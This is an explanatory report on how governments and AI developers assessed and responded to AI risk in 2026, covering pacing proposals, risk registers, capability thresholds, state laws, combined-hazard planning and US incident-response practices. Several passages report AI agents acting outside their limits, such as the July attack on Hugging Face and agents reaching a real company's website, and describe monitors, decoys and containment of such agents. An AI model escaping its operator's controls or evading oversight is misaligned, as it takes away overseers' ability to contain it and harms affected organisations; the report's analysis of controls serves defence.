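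In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that it is easy to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argues that agents with the same tendencies and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. Whether he is right to treat the attack as a near miss depends on what limited the damage. If the agents couldn't do more, better models remove that protection. If they had no reason to do more, because they were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored, greater ability alone is less alarming. The public transcripts give some support to both explanations, so the attack is a good reason to improve controls but poor evidence for any particular probability of catastrophe.

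### How spending fades after an emergency

Even when people take a warning seriously, the funding to prepare for it may not last. After the attacks of 2001, the US government began paying hospitals to prepare for emergencies. Funding for the main programme fell from $515 million a year in its early years to about $275 million by 2020, when Covid arrived. Officials also handed out about 85 million protective masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them.

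Voters may be part of the reason. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. International spending on pandemic preparedness has also fallen short since Covid. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed an additional $10.5 billion a year in outside funding for it. A new Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion over its first two years.

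South Korea did better after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) killed 38 people there in 2015. The government changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved a Covid test in February 2020, within weeks of the country's first case. The legal change lasted through the years between outbreaks, which an annual budget probably would not have done as well.

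### What changed after the 2026 intrusions

The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 are a recent test of how institutions react to a near miss. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over competitors. In June, Amodei called for stronger regulation, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing advanced models. Because this push for regulation began before the July attack on Hugging Face, the safety proposals that followed the attack can't all be attributed to it.

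OpenAI's first response, announced in August, was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

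More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree about what they want. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

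Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how badly agents can behave. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers, but researchers can now learn plenty from studying them. He proposes starting with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then international agreements. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, the heads of OpenAI and xAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind expressed support.

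In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

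On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or require a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while checking quite different things. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early 2027.

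Anthropic has carried out the first part of Amodei's plan. In October it gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, although Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data.

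A separate METR review, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster.

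On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help develop more capable ones.

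Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because the company set both the original date and the new one. It also found that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. But the article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Even a real delay would have only a modest effect on speed. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, stopping completely for six weeks would still leave it with almost 1.8 years' progress that year, and Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues.

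The best-documented change in preparation is that Anthropic has outside evaluators working inside the company, which follows from an essay that cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason. OpenAI's stronger controls and Anthropic's transfer of engineers probably matter more for safety, but the public evidence for them is mainly the companies' own statements. The letter and the accord have so far produced requests and promises. The November delay is a real decision, but it doesn't restore the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, because the company can choose whether to delay the next model. That pledge wasn't very secure either, since Anthropic was able to drop it.

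Amodei now wants some of these measures in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. Among these limits, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

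Nearly all of this effort is meant to make harmful events less likely. None of it has provided hospitals with more nurses, generators or offline copies of their records, so it has done little to help society limit the damage if prevention fails.

### A rule for dividing the money

The planner should fund shared measures first, because an analyst who looks at one hazard at a time will undervalue them. Suppose cyberattacks cost a region an average of $20 million a year and outbreaks cost $30 million. Spending $1 million on reserve staff would avert 5 per cent of both losses, or $2.5 million. Spending the same sum on a disease-detection laboratory would avert 7 per cent of the outbreak losses, or $2.1 million. Someone responsible only for outbreaks would choose the laboratory, because the staff would avert just $1.5 million of outbreak losses.

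The next million spent on staff will usually achieve less. If it averted only 2 per cent of both losses, or $1 million, the laboratory would be the better purchase. Shared measures are therefore worth buying only until a special measure would do more good for the same money.

Some hazards also need a protected minimum of funding. Reserve nurses and paper charts can keep a ward open, but they can't produce a vaccine against an engineered virus. The minimum should cover whatever would take too long to rebuild in an emergency, such as a trained laboratory team or a contract for vaccine production. It should be in a multi-year budget so that a minister cannot spend it on this winter's crisis. With $10 million, the region might put $6 million into shared measures and $2.5 million into the protected minimum, and hold back $1.5 million to allocate as evidence arrives, though the exact split is a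 matter of judgement.

People can stop questioning a protected budget. To avoid this, the planner should name the capability each part pays for, review the budget on a fixed date, and write down in advance what evidence would change the allocation.

| New evidence | What to do with the money |
|---|---|
| A randomised trial finds that current models greatly improve novices' laboratory work | Move flexible money to detecting and treating unusual infections |
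| An AI-assisted attack keeps a hospital offline for longer than its paper system can cope | Buy more offline copies and reserve staff |
| Independent tests show that a safeguard blocks most of the misuse it targets | Spend less on that hazard, but keep the protected minimum |
| Near-term emergencies use up the reserve staff every year | Add staff before buying anything that depends on them |
| An alarming forecast appears without new data | Leave the allocation alone and check what the forecast assumes |
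| A year passes without a disaster | Leave the allocation alone |

The last row will be the hardest to act on, because years without a catastrophe make preparation look wasteful. Suppose the planner does not know whether the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 or 2 per cent. The probability of ten years without one would be about 90 per cent in the first case and 82 per cent in the second, so a decade without a catastrophe would barely help the planner tell which figure is right.

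## Deciding who assesses risks across domains

To fund shared measures first, a region needs someone to work out which measures help with several hazards. An official responsible for a single hazard is badly placed to do that, but governments and AI developers still assess most risks one domain at a time.

### Three ways to divide the work

Each hazard usually has its own assessor, such as a health ministry for outbreaks and a cyber agency for attacks, so the people who know each subject also answer for mistakes about it. The weakness is that each assessor assumes the others won't need the same response capacity at the same time. In the invented region with 100 units of response capacity, each assessor would write a plan that needs 70 units. A reviewer who read the plans separately would approve both and miss the shortage of 40 units that would occur if the two events coincided.

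A central office would notice that both plans rely on the same nurses. But its generalists would know less about each hazard and would learn about changes later. In the earlier dependency audit, for example, only someone familiar with the hospital's laboratory would have known that its staff logged in through an outside cloud provider. Ministries may also stop preparing for a risk once another office is responsible for it.

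The remaining option is to leave each domain with its current owner and make a central team responsible for the interactions. The health ministry would still assess outbreaks, for example. The central team would collect the assumptions behind each assessment, check whether they can all be true at once, and commission work on the most important interactions. This fails if the ministries can ignore the team's questions.

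This third arrangement is probably the best for AI. Five hazards have only 20 links, counting each direction separately, so a small team could examine every one. A national list of 87 risks has 7,482 links, which the team would have to screen first.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has come fairly close to the third arrangement. A lead government department owns each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact with a common method, and panels of experts review the results. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office makes its COBR Directorate responsible for the whole system. The directorate also runs the government's crisis response. The full National Security Risk Assessment is classified, but the UK government released a public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July.

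UK government departments assess malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) classes AI as a chronic risk, which gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, rather than an acute risk, which is an event that needs an emergency response.

That makes sense for job losses or a slow decline in public trust, but less sense for a sudden loss of control over AI agents. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science ministry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide's summary of the July changes lists new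 entries for digital failures and cyberattacks on water systems, but none for loss of control.

The rules do require the owner of an acute risk to show, at every update, how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse. The owner of cyber risk, for example, must consider how AI changes cyberattacks. But this requirement doesn't cover combinations of acute risks, such as a cyberattack during an outbreak.

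The register has eight "linked scenarios" in addition to its 87 standalone risks. Judging by the numbering on the guide's chart, the linked scenarios are mostly variants of one risk, such as coastal, river and surface-water flooding, rather than combinations of different risks. The guide does advise companies to consider how their plans would work if power and water failed together. That is good advice, but a company cannot find out how many others are relying on the same water tankers.

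The most detailed public work on links between risks is the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 chronic risks but omits the usual probabilities, on the grounds that they are less useful for lasting problems that affect whole systems. Officials and outside experts instead mapped which risks affect which others. The AI entry links AI to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, fraud, organised crime, disinformation, vulnerable people and the dominance of large technology companies. It also discusses lost jobs, but not chatbots' effects on mental health.

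The map helps show where to intervene. The dominance of technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it, so according to the analysis it needs measures of its own. However, counting links doesn't measure their strength, and 19 weak links could matter less than one strong one. The analysis also covers only one point in time, and the government plans to carry out the next one before the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029.

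Some domain owners examine combinations of hazards themselves. The UK Health Security Agency made "combined events" one of the seven themes in its first national assessment of health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition*, which covers acute threats over five years. A health agency is well placed to study a heatwave during an outbreak, but it would need help from a cyber agency to study ransomware during one.

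Dividing the work by department caused problems during the pandemic. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system, and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. It also called for risk assessments that consider how risks could combine to worsen an emergency. The government kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office piloted independent panels that will examine plans for the most severe crises. It is also reviewing the assessment method so that departments consider several scenarios for a risk, with changes due from 2027.

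Several scenarios for each risk would be an improvement, but they would not show what happens when two risks coincide. The COBR Directorate would need a duty to assess named combinations, such as a long computer failure during a pandemic, and to tell both departments what it found.

### The United States and the European Union

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 has a much broader scope. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for assessing threats that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The assessment must cover the next 30 years and estimate the cumulative risk. Officials must repeat it every ten years.

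Willis and colleagues at RAND carried out the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. It describes AI both as a hazard in its own right and as something that could amplify nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Including these links is more informative than only listing AI separately, although the assessment explains them mainly in words. Describing AI in both ways also makes double counting easy, since a pandemic that someone engineered with AI could belong under two of the six headings.

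A ten-year interval between assessments suits asteroids but is far too long for AI. The first assessment came out before any of the cyber results and intrusions of 2026, and the next may not be due until the 2030s.

The European Union acknowledged in its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 that it had no integrated assessment of risks, threats and their cascading effects, and described its crisis tools as fragmented across institutions and agencies. The European Commission's *Preparedness* lists a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats among the strategy's main actions, along with a crisis dashboard for decision-makers. The Commission planned the assessment for 2026. PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes a supporting study of 47 risks, including cross-border ones.

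| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A lead department for each risk, with the Cabinet Office over the whole system | Homeland Security and its emergency agency | The Commission, for the planned assessment |
| How AI is classed | A chronic risk | One of six catastrophic hazards, and an amplifier of others | Not yet known for this assessment; the AI Act regulates AI separately |
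| Time horizon | Two years for malicious risks, five for others; longer for chronic risks | 30 years | Not yet known |
| Interactions | Mapped for chronic risks; owners must consider how these affect acute ones | Described, mainly in words | Promised |

None of the three has published a probability for two AI-related hazards striking together, though even a plausible range would be useful.

### How AI developers set thresholds

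AI developers also divide risk by domain. They test a model for particular dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it passes a threshold. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

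OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition makes it difficult for gradual harms to qualify, such as dependence on chatbots or the slow loss of entry-level jobs. These harms might also reduce a society's capacity to respond, which is central to Bales's and Kasirzadeh's arguments.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still has capability thresholds, such as one for help with making chemical or biological weapons. It also relies on regular risk reports, in which the company explains how its models' abilities, the threats and its safeguards relate to each other. The company could also use these reports to discuss how hazards combine.

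The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, a company has to test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health. Finally, it has to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. This last step comes closest to a duty to consider the risks together, but the Code leaves the method largely to the company, which might conclude that the overall risk is acceptable because each individual risk is.

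### A model below every threshold

That conclusion can be wrong. In the invented region where attacks and outbreaks were linked, expected unmet need was 0.10 × 0.15 × 40, or 0.6 units a year.

Suppose a new model makes attacks 20 per cent more likely. It also helps criminals choose weeks when the wards are full, which raises the chance that an attack falls in such a week from 0.15 to 0.18. People use it to flood hospitals with plausible but false requests, so the shortage grows to 48 units. Expected unmet need is now 0.12 × 0.18 × 48, or about 1.04 units, an increase of 73 per cent. If the developer's threshold were a 50 per cent increase in any one factor, the model would pass every test, because each factor rose by only 20 per cent.

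The same arithmetic applies to benefits. A model that helped staff repair flaws and work faster, and so reduced each factor by 20 per cent, would cut expected unmet need by nearly half. Most models probably bring both harms and benefits, and nobody has measured the net effect.

The US Government Accountability Office obtained bombing plans from chatbots, which suggests where separate thresholds may leave gaps. OpenAI's three tracked categories do not include conventional explosives, yet a bombing would fill the same hospital wards as an outbreak.

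There is still a good case for keeping separate thresholds. A company can test whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, but it can't experiment on a whole society. Clear thresholds also make it harder for managers to explain away a bad result. It would be sensible to add a joint review whenever a model comes close to two thresholds at once. The developer wouldn't know the region's capacity, such as how many nurses it has, so it would have to share its results, including those just below the thresholds, with a government team that does.

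### What state laws count as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

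Because the definition refers to a "single incident", it does not clearly cover harm that accumulates. If a model helped criminals attack 20 hospitals on separate occasions and four patients died each time, the 80 deaths would probably not count together, even if the hospitals failed because they could no longer send patients to one another. A lawyer might argue, however, that one campaign is one incident.

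| Where the definition comes from | What counts as catastrophic or severe |
|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| The 2025 survey of 272 experts | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage |
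| The US Act of 2022 | Significant harm to civilisation on a global scale |

An attack that killed 60 people could meet California's definition and none of the others. A central team that receives reports under several of these definitions therefore has to record the actual deaths and losses, because "catastrophic" does not mean the same thing in each.

California law requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require an outside audit, but companies must disclose how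 much they used outside evaluators.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the law largely into line with California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better for studying interactions because that office also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. It can see whether an AI incident occurred during another emergency.

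Illinois legislators have debated compulsory outside audits as well as limits on developers' liability. Under one 2026 bill, SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for certain large-scale harms if it had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill set the threshold for these harms at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. This would give developers a reason to publish their plans, but they could qualify without having considered combined risks.

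### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists offers a formula that people from different domains can share: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat means the people or systems that could cause harm, along with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm. Disaster specialists use a similar formula, but with a natural hazard in place of an adversary.

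It helps identify different ways to reduce the same risk. Polio vaccination, for instance, greatly lowered vulnerability without eliminating the virus. During the Cold War, hotlines made leaders less likely to misread each other, while treaties limited the size of the arsenals.

The federation warns that the formula is a rough guide, because the three terms can depend on one another. Suppose criminals will attack one of two hospitals this year. An attack would succeed with a probability of 0.9 at the first and 0.1 at the second, and a successful attack would cost either hospital $10 million. An analyst who thinks the two targets are equally likely would calculate an expected loss of $5 million. But if the criminals can tell which hospital is weaker, they will choose it, and the expected loss is $9 million.

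Now suppose the first hospital improves its defences and its probability falls to 0.05. An analyst who assumes that the criminals will still attack it expects a loss of $0.5 million. But they switch to the second hospital, so the expected loss is $1 million. The spending was still worthwhile, but it reduced the expected loss by less than the formula suggested. This mistake is especially likely when the hospitals have separate owners, because the first hospital's manager sees only that attacks have stopped.

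One organisation may struggle to manage AI risks even if it is well run. Nuclear plants and aircraft carriers have achieved good safety records through constant monitoring, learning from small failures and letting staff stop work when something looks wrong, but they developed these habits inside tightly controlled organisations. AI systems often cross several organisations, and a warning sign in one may mean little until someone compares it with a warning sign in another.

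The study's workshops, which had over 300 participants, focused on biology, cyber security, nuclear risk and military uses, so mental health and jobs received less attention. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the study and was a partner in it.

The federation first recommends strengthening the government's own capacity. It wants more money for the federal centre that tests AI models, a reserve of technical specialists that agencies could call on in a crisis, and trusted channels for developers to share sensitive information. It also recommends sharing warnings with other governments and setting clear rules for officials' use of AI. Its five other sets of recommendations cover testing and early warning, control over access to dangerous models, careful use of AI in high-risk settings, support for defenders, and resilience when prevention fails.

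The federation's most relevant proposal for combined risk is to develop methods for estimating real-world harm from test results, which a central team needs in order to use a developer's tests. It also calls for better coordination between agencies, but its detailed plan for government capacity does not make any one office responsible for interactions between hazards. Without such an office, agencies could gather better information and still not combine it.

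### A one-page specification

The specification below is for a national government. It starts with the decision the assessment is meant to inform, because an assessment without one can easily become a long list that nobody uses.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision | How to divide next year's reserve budget between shared measures and special ones |
| Owner | A named head of a central interactions team, who can require an answer from any department within 30 days |
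| Scope | All 20 links between the five hazards, with full study of those that could change the decision |
| Time horizon | Two years for malicious acts and five for other events, with slower harms on a separate page |
| Inputs | Each department's baseline entry and planning assumptions; a count of available staff and equipment; dependency audits; incident reports; developers' test results, including near misses on thresholds |
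| Output | For each important link, the evidence grade, a plausible range and the value at which the decision would change |
| Update interval | Every six months, and within two weeks of an incident that crosses domains or a model passing a developer's threshold |
| Dissent | Any department or outside reviewer may attach one page with its own estimate, its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind; the minister must reply in writing |

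Updating every six months is a compromise. Monthly updates would take up much of the departments' time, and most would change nothing, while a yearly update could miss a whole generation of models. The extra updates cover sudden changes, so the team should write down in advance which events will trigger them.

The rule on dissent exists because experts often have disagreements about AI that more data will not quickly settle. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would support or challenge any proposal, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time. If it isn't, the minister has to decide while the experts still disagree, and needs to know what they disagree about.

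Suppose the central team estimates that the chance of an outbreak in a year with an attack is 0.15, while the health ministry puts it at 0.08. In the earlier calculation, extra capacity was worth buying only if that chance was at least 0.10. The average is 0.115, so a report that gave only the average would support the purchase. The minister would not learn that the department with the most knowledge of outbreaks had advised against it.

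## Planning the response to simultaneous emergencies

Even if the minister buys the 20 extra units of capacity, the invented region will have 120 units for an attack and an outbreak that together need 140. Planners have to close the remaining shortfall by deciding in advance what the region can do without. Separate plans for cyberattacks and outbreaks tend to leave this undecided.

### Working through the steps

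The planner first lists essential services rather than the organisations that provide them, because a hospital performs emergency surgery but also runs a payroll office and a car park. The planner then sets a minimum level for each service and a limit on how long it can stop. Dialysis patients usually need treatment three times a week, for example, so a dialysis unit can close for a day but not for a week.

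The table gives invented entries for the region.

| Service | Minimum level | Longest stop | Method that needs no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | Treat life-threatening cases, and match blood within an hour | Minutes | Paper charts, handwritten labels and staff who carry results |
| Dialysis | Two sessions a week for each patient | Two days | A printed list of patients and their treatment settings |
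| Emergency calls | Answer every call within two minutes | Minutes | Radios, and staff at fire stations who take reports in person |
| Drinking water | 15 litres a person each day | One day | Valves that staff can turn by hand, and tankers |
| Buying food and medicine | A small daily purchase for every household | Two days | Cash and paper vouchers |

A full response to either emergency takes 70 teams, so the region's original 100 cannot fully respond to both at once. They may be enough to hold services at minimum levels. Suppose this takes 45 teams in an attack and 50 in an outbreak, or 95 for both. The region can then manage with all 100 teams, but if one in ten staff is ill, only 90 are available and it is five short.

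These totals are right only if no two plans count on the same people or equipment. To check, the planner puts every person, vehicle, generator and contract named in the plans into one list and looks for repeats. The same nurse might appear in a hospital's plan, a volunteer ambulance crew and the army reserve. Shared contracts are easier to miss. If 12 hospitals each pay the same security firm for emergency help, and the firm has four teams, a campaign against all 12 would leave eight waiting.

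Such campaigns may be becoming more common. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that attackers are using tools such as ARTEX, which was found in the South Korean bank thefts, against US agencies and critical infrastructure. The tools exploit the same weaknesses as before but let attackers reach more organisations at once. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not say how many incidents there were, so the size of any increase is unclear. Still, a hospital that plans to borrow staff from neighbouring hospitals should allow for those hospitals being under attack too.

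The planner then decides which services to stop, and in what order, when there are too few teams. Routine operations might stop first, then non-urgent clinics, with emergency surgery and blood matching last. Setting the order in advance avoids leaving the choice to exhausted managers in the middle of the night, who will make it badly and may give the last team to the hospital that complains most loudly. Publishing the order also lets residents object beforehand.

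Organisations need a similar order for isolating their networked systems. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends working out in advance which systems staff can isolate without stopping essential work, and the consequences of doing nothing. A hospital could probably disconnect its billing system immediately, but might keep the blood bank's system running until paper records were ready. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may shut down too much if they cannot tell how far an AI incident has spread.

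Someone also needs the authority to act. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. MeriTalk cites research by another security company, Elastic, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Both companies have products to sell, but CISA has also asked organisations to name the people who may contain an attack. A hospital could give one person on every shift, and a deputy, written permission to disconnect the records system for up to four hours without asking anyone.

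The last step is to make sure people can work without a network. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's files may also encrypt its emergency plan, so each ward needs a printed copy with telephone numbers and blank forms. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, suggests asking separately how staff would work with a degraded service and with none. For instance, staff don't need radios if the telephones are only slow.

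### Shared and special capabilities

Some capabilities are useful in nearly every emergency. Backup communications let a hospital reach its staff whether a cyberattack or a storm has cut the telephones. Generators, trained reserves, and a way to distribute cash and food are similarly versatile, as is public information if people already trust whoever supplies it. All-hazards planners build these capabilities once and add special ones only where needed.

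| Special capability | When it is needed | Why general capacity is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and diagnostics | An outbreak, especially of an unfamiliar disease | Reserve nurses cannot identify or prevent an infection without them |
| Isolation of AI systems | Agents act outside their limits | Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several services |
| Military crisis channels | Armed forces may misread an accident or a cyberattack | Officials need a connection that the other side will answer and believe |
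| Mental-health surge care | Many people are in distress at once, or a chatbot they depend on disappears | General reserves are not trained to treat psychosis or assess the risk of suicide |
| Financial liquidity | Sound banks or firms cannot obtain cash | Food parcels do not stop a bank run, which usually takes a central bank |

The second row draws on a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants wanted responders to be able to revoke an agent's credentials and permissions, as well as isolate the machine it runs on.

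Britain's response to Covid suffered because the country lacked preparations specific to the hazard. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had prepared mainly for influenza and had no system ready for large-scale testing and tracing. Emergency committees and a public information campaign could not make up for this in the first months.

All-hazards planning has other limits. Everyone may need the same general capability at once, as when every hospital orders generator fuel from one supplier. The response to one emergency can also make another worse. A food distribution centre draws a crowd, which is dangerous during an outbreak, and disconnecting a network to stop an intruder may disable the website where people book disease tests. All-hazards planning also works poorly for slow harms. When hiring falls over five years, there is no single day on which anyone would declare an emergency,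 and cash payments designed to cover a fortnight do not make up for the loss of a career.

### Why good plans can fail together

Suppose the region stores both its cyber plan and its outbreak plan with one cloud provider, which is unavailable for one day in 1,000. Each plan seems to be accessible 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the emergency is an attack on that provider, both plans are unavailable when staff need them. A planner therefore has to ask how likely a plan is to work during the emergency it is for, because its average reliability can be very misleading. The dependency audit described earlier can identify the shared provider if the auditor includes the emergency plans and the tools for carrying them out.

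Specialists are a shared dependency too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research institute, observes that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies. If a leading model misbehaved at several customers at once, the hospital, the bank and the government might all call the same engineers, who would be busy with their own company's systems. The planner should find out how many incidents the engineers could handle at once and which customers they would help first. The plan should assume that the customers they would help last will get no specialist help.

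### The US practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published on 16 October, is official US guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. Its ten voluntary practices cover five stages. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments where developers test models.

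| Stage | Practices | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready | Give each agent only the access its task requires, and run drills |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; stop undesired activity | Save the model and its logs, stop the affected agents and pause similar ones |
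| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Warn every organisation whose systems the agents compromised, even if it was not the final target |

"Super intelligence" in the title is US federal agencies' new term for "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order told agencies to make this replacement, or use SI for short, in their official communications and non-statutory documents. The term does not mean that the agencies believe these systems surpass humans, and CISA even uses it for the AI agents in criminals' hacking tools. Anyone searching US documents from late 2026 needs to look for both terms.

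A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator imposed, even if no one outside the operator is harmed. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits the definition of a control incident. If OpenAI's staff had closed the route to the internet before any agent used it, the incident would have been a near-miss. The intrusions during Irregular's tests are harder to classify, because the developers had told their models to attack a target, and in one scenario a real company's website had the same name as the fictional target. A lawyer could argue that the operator had instructed the attack, although the real company was plainly outside the intended task.

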